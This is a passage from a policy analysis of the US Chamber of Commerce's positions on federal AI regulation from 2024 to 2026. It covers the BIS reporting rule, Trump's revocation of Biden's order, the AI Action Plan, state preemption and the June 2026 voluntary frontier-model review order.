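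In 2024, BIS noted that all or virtually all models then in use were below the threshold. Two years later, most new Claude models were still below it despite being far more capable. Better training methods explain much of the gain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results in the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. In a March 2025 message quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

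This supports the Chamber's criticism of computing power as a measure of risk, but knowing the number in advance is still an advantage. Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds, and BIS could have lowered this one. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed cutting the usual threshold for regulating large developers' models to a tenth of its level, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses 10^26 operations.

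Even with Kaplan's figure, the rule could have reached a company like Anthropic in two other ways. First, the figure applied only to "most" models, and one commenter in the backslashN discussion guessed that the largest Claude models had exceeded 10^26. Second, a company with a large enough cluster would have had to report whatever the size of its models. BIS might then have asked about smaller models, since its questions covered dual-use foundation models, which it defined without a computing threshold. But the notice was ambiguous, because BIS also said that it intended the duty for models that met its technical conditions.

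### The objection to the Defense Production Act

Other critics wanted to stop the reports altogether. In January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking Biden's use of the Act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act.

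Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, made the objection at a House hearing on March 21. She said the Act gives the president extraordinary powers to secure critical goods in a war or emergency, but the country was not at war, and AI was not a temporary emergency. The new powers would therefore have no natural end. "What does this have to do with defense production?" she asked, according to the House record. She also doubted that the Commerce Department could protect companies' secrets, since hackers had broken into its staff's email the year before.

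In *Chilson Testimony*, Neil Chilson (2024) told the House Oversight Committee that Biden could legally direct the government's own use of AI and ask agencies to gather information or apply their existing powers, but that the new obligations on private companies were a misuse of the Defense Production Act. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, later accused Biden of "abusing emergency power authorities" to impose excessive regulation on the industry. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

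BIS had a reasonable answer to part of this. It was using the Act's power to gather information, not to order production, and the passage it cited does not require a war or an emergency. The Act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security. But BIS's industry surveys usually cover topics such as jobs, supply chains, finances and production. Its proposal went well beyond that by requiring quarterly reports, with no end date, that covered tests of whether a model can copy itself. BIS published the proposal almost six months after Mace spoke, and it gave some support to her complaint that the powers in Biden's order had no natural end.

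No known statement by Crenshaw or another Chamber official makes this argument about the AI reports. The closest is the Chamber's warning to agencies, in its technology priorities for 2026, against "misapplying" existing powers, such as those in national security laws, to control domestic matters unrelated to security. Crenshaw signed the web version of those priorities. The warning matches the critics' reasoning but doesn't mention the Defense Production Act or the BIS proposal. It also came more than a year after the Chamber had the chance to make the argument to BIS and instead asked for fewer reports.

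### What became of the rule

The proposed rule never took effect, so companies never had to file the quarterly reports, although those that received the January 2024 survey did have to answer it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, about three months after the comment period closed, which removed the instruction BIS was carrying out. BIS appears to have issued neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal.

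## The revocation, the AI Action Plan and Trump's later orders

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. It was one of a long list of orders he canceled together under the title "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). He did not issue a separate order on AI that day.

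The revocation ended leading developers' duty to share safety test results with the government, as MacKenzie noted in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected agencies' completed reports and recommendations to stay in place unless the agencies replaced them, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

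Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy. He told his advisers to find any actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with that policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025), and he ordered the AI Action Plan. Eric Gastfriend, who led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy (MacKenzie, *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*). The think tank New America (2025) argued in its comments on the plan that the administration should build on existing foundations.

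The Chamber appears to have issued no statement on either order that week. In August 2025, Sean Heather, its senior vice president for antitrust, praised Trump for canceling a different Biden order, on competition, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds White House Revocation of Biden Order on Competition* (2025). On AI, the Chamber's approval first appears in a letter of March 14, 2025, which endorsed the aims of the new order, not the revocation itself.

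### The March 2025 letter

OSTP and the National Science Foundation had asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) opened its reply by agreeing with Trump that AI policy should promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security". It also quoted Vice President JD Vance's February warning in Paris that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks.

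Tom Quaadman, by then the Chamber's senior vice president of economic policy, wrote the letter, according to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*, which listed 11 main recommendations. Quaadman asked for risk-based rules, flexible privacy regimes and recognition that trustworthy AI is a partnership. He also wanted more investment in research, a workforce ready for AI and open government data. The other five recommendations covered intellectual property, cross-border data flows, international standards, benefits for smaller companies and the use of AI in cyber defense.

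He also asked for consistent rather than fragmented policy, support for open-source AI, and adherence to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

Most of the Chamber's list repeated positions it already held under Biden. Quaadman restated the 2023 commission's risk-based approach. He also recalled a 2023 proposal to Senate leaders for an assistant secretary of commerce who would coordinate AI policy outside national security.

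### What the Chamber praised in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* (Cooper, Klapper and colleagues, 2025) describes the three orders Trump signed with it. The orders were meant to promote exports of complete American AI systems, speed up data center construction, and have agencies buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

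Neil Bradley welcomed the plan the same day. In a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), he said it would help fix a regulatory landscape "hobbled by conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach". He also praised its proposals on permits, energy and diplomacy. He did not mention Biden or give an example of the overreach.

Michael Richards went into more detail on August 1. In his article, Richards (2025) wrote that the plan reflected many of the core principles in the Chamber's March letter, and he picked out four pieces of work:

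- asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back
- finding regulations and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI, and revising or repealing them
- considering a state's AI rules when deciding on federal funding
- reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and orders for undue burdens on AI

The last item went further than Quaadman's 2023 warning that the commission should stay within its powers, because it covered cases the commission had already brought or settled.

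All four items concern loosening or discouraging regulation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, shows that the plan also covered evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments, biosecurity measures and research on interpretability (how models work internally). Neither Bradley nor Richards mentioned these.

The omission matters because the federal government would still examine powerful models for security risks, which was also a purpose of the reports Biden wanted. But a short press statement cannot cover 90 actions, and most of the Chamber's members buy AI and would never face such an evaluation. In October Richards told OSTP that the Chamber "strongly supports" the plan, without excluding any part of it.

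The evidence partly supports his claim about the March letter. Open-source AI, research and worker training appear in both Quaadman's recommendations and AGORA's summary. Quaadman also raised privacy and cross-border data flows, which the summary does not mention, though it is only a paragraph long.

The consumer group Public Citizen saw the same plan as a danger to the public. In *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, the group objected to the funding item that Richards had praised, calling it "back-door preemption". A state that feared losing federal money might drop an AI law even though Congress had never voted to override it.

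### The October 2025 letter to OSTP

The request for information that Richards had welcomed came out on September 26, 2025. He answered on October 27 with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a 15-page letter far more specific than his 2024 letter to NIST.

Richards wrote that software companies waited 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department to approve cloud products and AI models, and he asked for faster approvals and temporary waivers. He wanted regulators to let banks try automated filing of reports on suspicious transactions, which people currently have to review. He also asked for a narrow exemption from the laws on child sexual abuse material, because testers who check whether a model will produce such images may break the law. Finally, he asked for more money and technical staff for the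 agencies that evaluate AI.

His proposal on discrimination would change the law much more. Richards wrote that claims involving AI should generally require proof of intent, and proof that the model "actually incorporated protected-class information". If a hiring tool never saw applicants' race but favored people who lived near the office, and as a result rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, the rejected applicants would have no claim under his test. An employer who applied the same rule by hand could still face a lawsuit, because federal employment law already allows some claims over unjustified disparities without proof of intent. The proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with the Chamber's usual position that existing law should apply to AI as it does to anything else.

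Near the end, Richards listed five documents from the Biden years that he wanted OSTP to review because they might conflict with the AI Action Plan:

| Document | What Richards asked for |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments by AI companies (September 2023) | Formally end them |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | Revise it to match the plan |
| Justice Department guidance on corporate compliance (September 2024) | Clarify or revise its treatment of AI risk |
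| Labor Department principles on AI and workers (October 2024) | Confirm their withdrawal or update them |
| NTIA report on open model weights (July 2024) | Check it against the plan's preference for open models |

The first two predate Biden's order, so neither the revocation nor the review under Executive Order 14179 clearly covered them. This partly supports Richards's complaint that companies could not tell which documents still applied. But the commitments were voluntary, and he did not name a company that the uncertainty had harmed.

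The request about the NIST framework is harder to reconcile with the Chamber's record. Crenshaw had praised the framework as the right kind of policy in 2022, Richards had asked NIST to build on it in 2024, and Quaadman had recommended adherence to it only seven months earlier. Richards explained the change by saying that state legislators were increasingly citing the framework as a "de facto regulatory baseline". The Chamber had supported the framework as a voluntary guide, which it would no longer be if a legislature wrote it into law.

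The rest of his reasoning is weaker. He feared that state citations would entrench conflicting standards, but if Colorado and Texas both refer to the same NIST document, their laws become more alike. Revising the framework would not stop legislators from citing it either, since they could cite the new version. The plan itself called for a narrower edit, in which NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Richards did not say whether he wanted more than that.

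In another letter to NIST that October, on a proposed standard for documenting datasets and models, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still strongly supported voluntary, industry-led standards in general.

Richards made a milder request about the NTIA report, which had largely met his 2024 requests, though NTIA had left room for later restrictions. He asked OSTP only to evaluate the report and make sure it did not "inadvertently discourage open innovation".

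### State laws and preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, became the Chamber's main request in these years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities* (2025) said that Congress "can" preempt state AI laws to prevent a patchwork. A year later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used stronger wording in its annual priorities, writing that Congress "must" stop states from passing sweeping AI laws that affect other states.

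(The 2025 list also has an early version of the warning against stretching national security laws to cover domestic policy. The Chamber wrote it before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, so it was making that general point within about seven months of its letter to BIS.)

In his August article, Richards asked for an "AI learning period", a pause that would give Congress time to write a targeted federal law before state rules multiplied. He made his fullest case in the October letter, where he argued that a small company selling in several states has to learn each state's rules and spend money on lawyers that it could otherwise spend on growth. Large companies, he argued, can absorb the same cost more easily. He accepted that states should keep some roles, such as regulating insurance.

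His figures need careful reading. He cited more than 1,100 state bills from 2025, but a company has to comply only with those that pass. For Colorado's SB-205, which regulates AI in fields such as employment, housing and health care, he quoted a Common Sense Institute forecast of up to 40,000 lost jobs and nearly $7 billion in lost output. The law had not yet taken effect. He also reported that most small business owners believe differing state laws will raise their costs, which shows that owners are worried but doesn't measure the costs themselves.

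On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general and the commerce secretary to identify and challenge state AI rules that conflict with his policy, and called for a federal framework to displace them, according to the Michigan Chamber's *Chamber encouraged by Trump AI order calling for national policy framework* (2025). The Michigan Chamber is separate from the US Chamber.

Crenshaw responded for the US Chamber that day, saying fragmented state laws could deprive small businesses and startups "of the tools they need to grow, innovate, and compete" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). He also called on Congress to make the policy permanent, which was realistic about the limits of an executive order. Sehgal (2026) explained those limits to Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*. Until a court or Congress acts, a company in Colorado still has to follow Colorado's law.

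The White House sent Congress its proposals, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on March 20, 2026. The framework recommends legislation but imposes no duties itself, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Under its proposals, states would keep what it treats as their core functions. They would not regulate AI development, penalize developers for what other people do with their systems, or restrict a lawful activity more heavily just because it involves AI, according to another Mondaq article.

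In a two-sentence reply, Bradley applauded Trump's "vision for a single national AI framework" and offered to work with both parties (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). He did not comment on the protections for children the White House had included. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist who had criticized Biden's reporting rule, thought the framework was meant "to build a larger tent", according to the Daily Herald.

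Critics of preemption mostly accept that 50 sets of rules cost more than one. They object to losing state protections before Congress has passed any of its own. Public Citizen wants enforceable federal law and regards the administration's approach as deregulation. The Chamber also says it wants a federal law, but a pause on state laws would start before Congress had passed one, and Congress might then never do so. Richards did not propose an end date for his learning period.

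### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The administration moved closer to Biden's concerns in 2026. Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed it on June 2. The administration had considered compulsory reviews but dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

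The reviews work in three steps:

1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency write benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models.
2. A developer of such a model may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the agencies choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

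Trump set an August 1, 2026 deadline for designing this framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. He also ordered a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), published in *Scientific American*, makes a similar judgment. Trump asked for more than Biden in one respect. Biden wanted companies to report their own test results, while under the June order officials may examine the model itself. Unlike Biden's order, however, Trump's lets companies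 refuse.

That choice drew most of the criticism. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but wanted Congress to make reviews compulsory, and so did the heads of two groups concerned with AI risk, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, called the order an important step in protecting critical infrastructure.

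The US Chamber does not appear to have responded. The order fits its preference for voluntary frameworks. But in 2024 the Chamber pressed BIS to keep companies' information confidential, and that concern applies even more when a company hands over an unreleased model.

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

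### Comment periods and deadlines under both presidents

Under Biden, the Chamber complained repeatedly that agencies were moving too fast. The Trump administration set comment periods of similar length.

| Consultation | Dates | Days | The Chamber on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, tasks under Biden's order | December 21, 2023 to February 2, 2024 | 43 | Asked for at least 60 more days |
| NTIA, open model weights | February 26 to March 27, 2024 | 30 | Asked for 60 more days |
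| OSTP and others, AI Action Plan | February 6 to March 15, 2025 | 37 | No known objection |
| OSTP, regulations that hold AI back | September 26 to October 27, 2025 (date of the Chamber's letter) | 31 | No known objection |

The dates for the AI Action Plan come from *Comments Received in Response to*, published by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. In spring 2025, NITRD allowed 30 days for comments on a new AI research strategy, according to its *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*.

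The Chamber might have had fair reasons for objecting only to the earlier periods. NIST's 43 days included Christmas and New Year. NIST also asked technical questions, whereas OSTP asked which policies and regulations business wanted changed, which a lobbying group already knows. The agencies had refused both requests for more time in 2024, so the Chamber may have stopped asking.

These reasons do not explain everything. NTIA's 30-day comment period included no major holiday season, and the Chamber had about as much time to write its October 2025 letter, which was much longer and more detailed than anything it sent NIST or NTIA in 2024. The AI Action Plan, which drew 10,068 responses, was also at least as broad a subject as open model weights.

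The Chamber may have had less to fear from haste when the government was looking for rules to remove. That would be an ordinary reason for a business lobby, but Quaadman gave a different one in 2023, when he warned of ill-informed rules, and a rushed repeal can be ill-informed too.

The deadlines in the June 2026 order are even tighter. Agencies had to finish many of the tasks within 30 to 60 days, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) called the timetable "aggressive". Biden had allowed 270 days for the plan on AI standards abroad. Cyber defense can justify more urgency than a standards plan, and the June framework is voluntary, although NIST's guidance was too. The Chamber has no known position on the June order,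 so its silence about these deadlines is weaker evidence of a double standard than its silence in 2025, when it answered both consultations.
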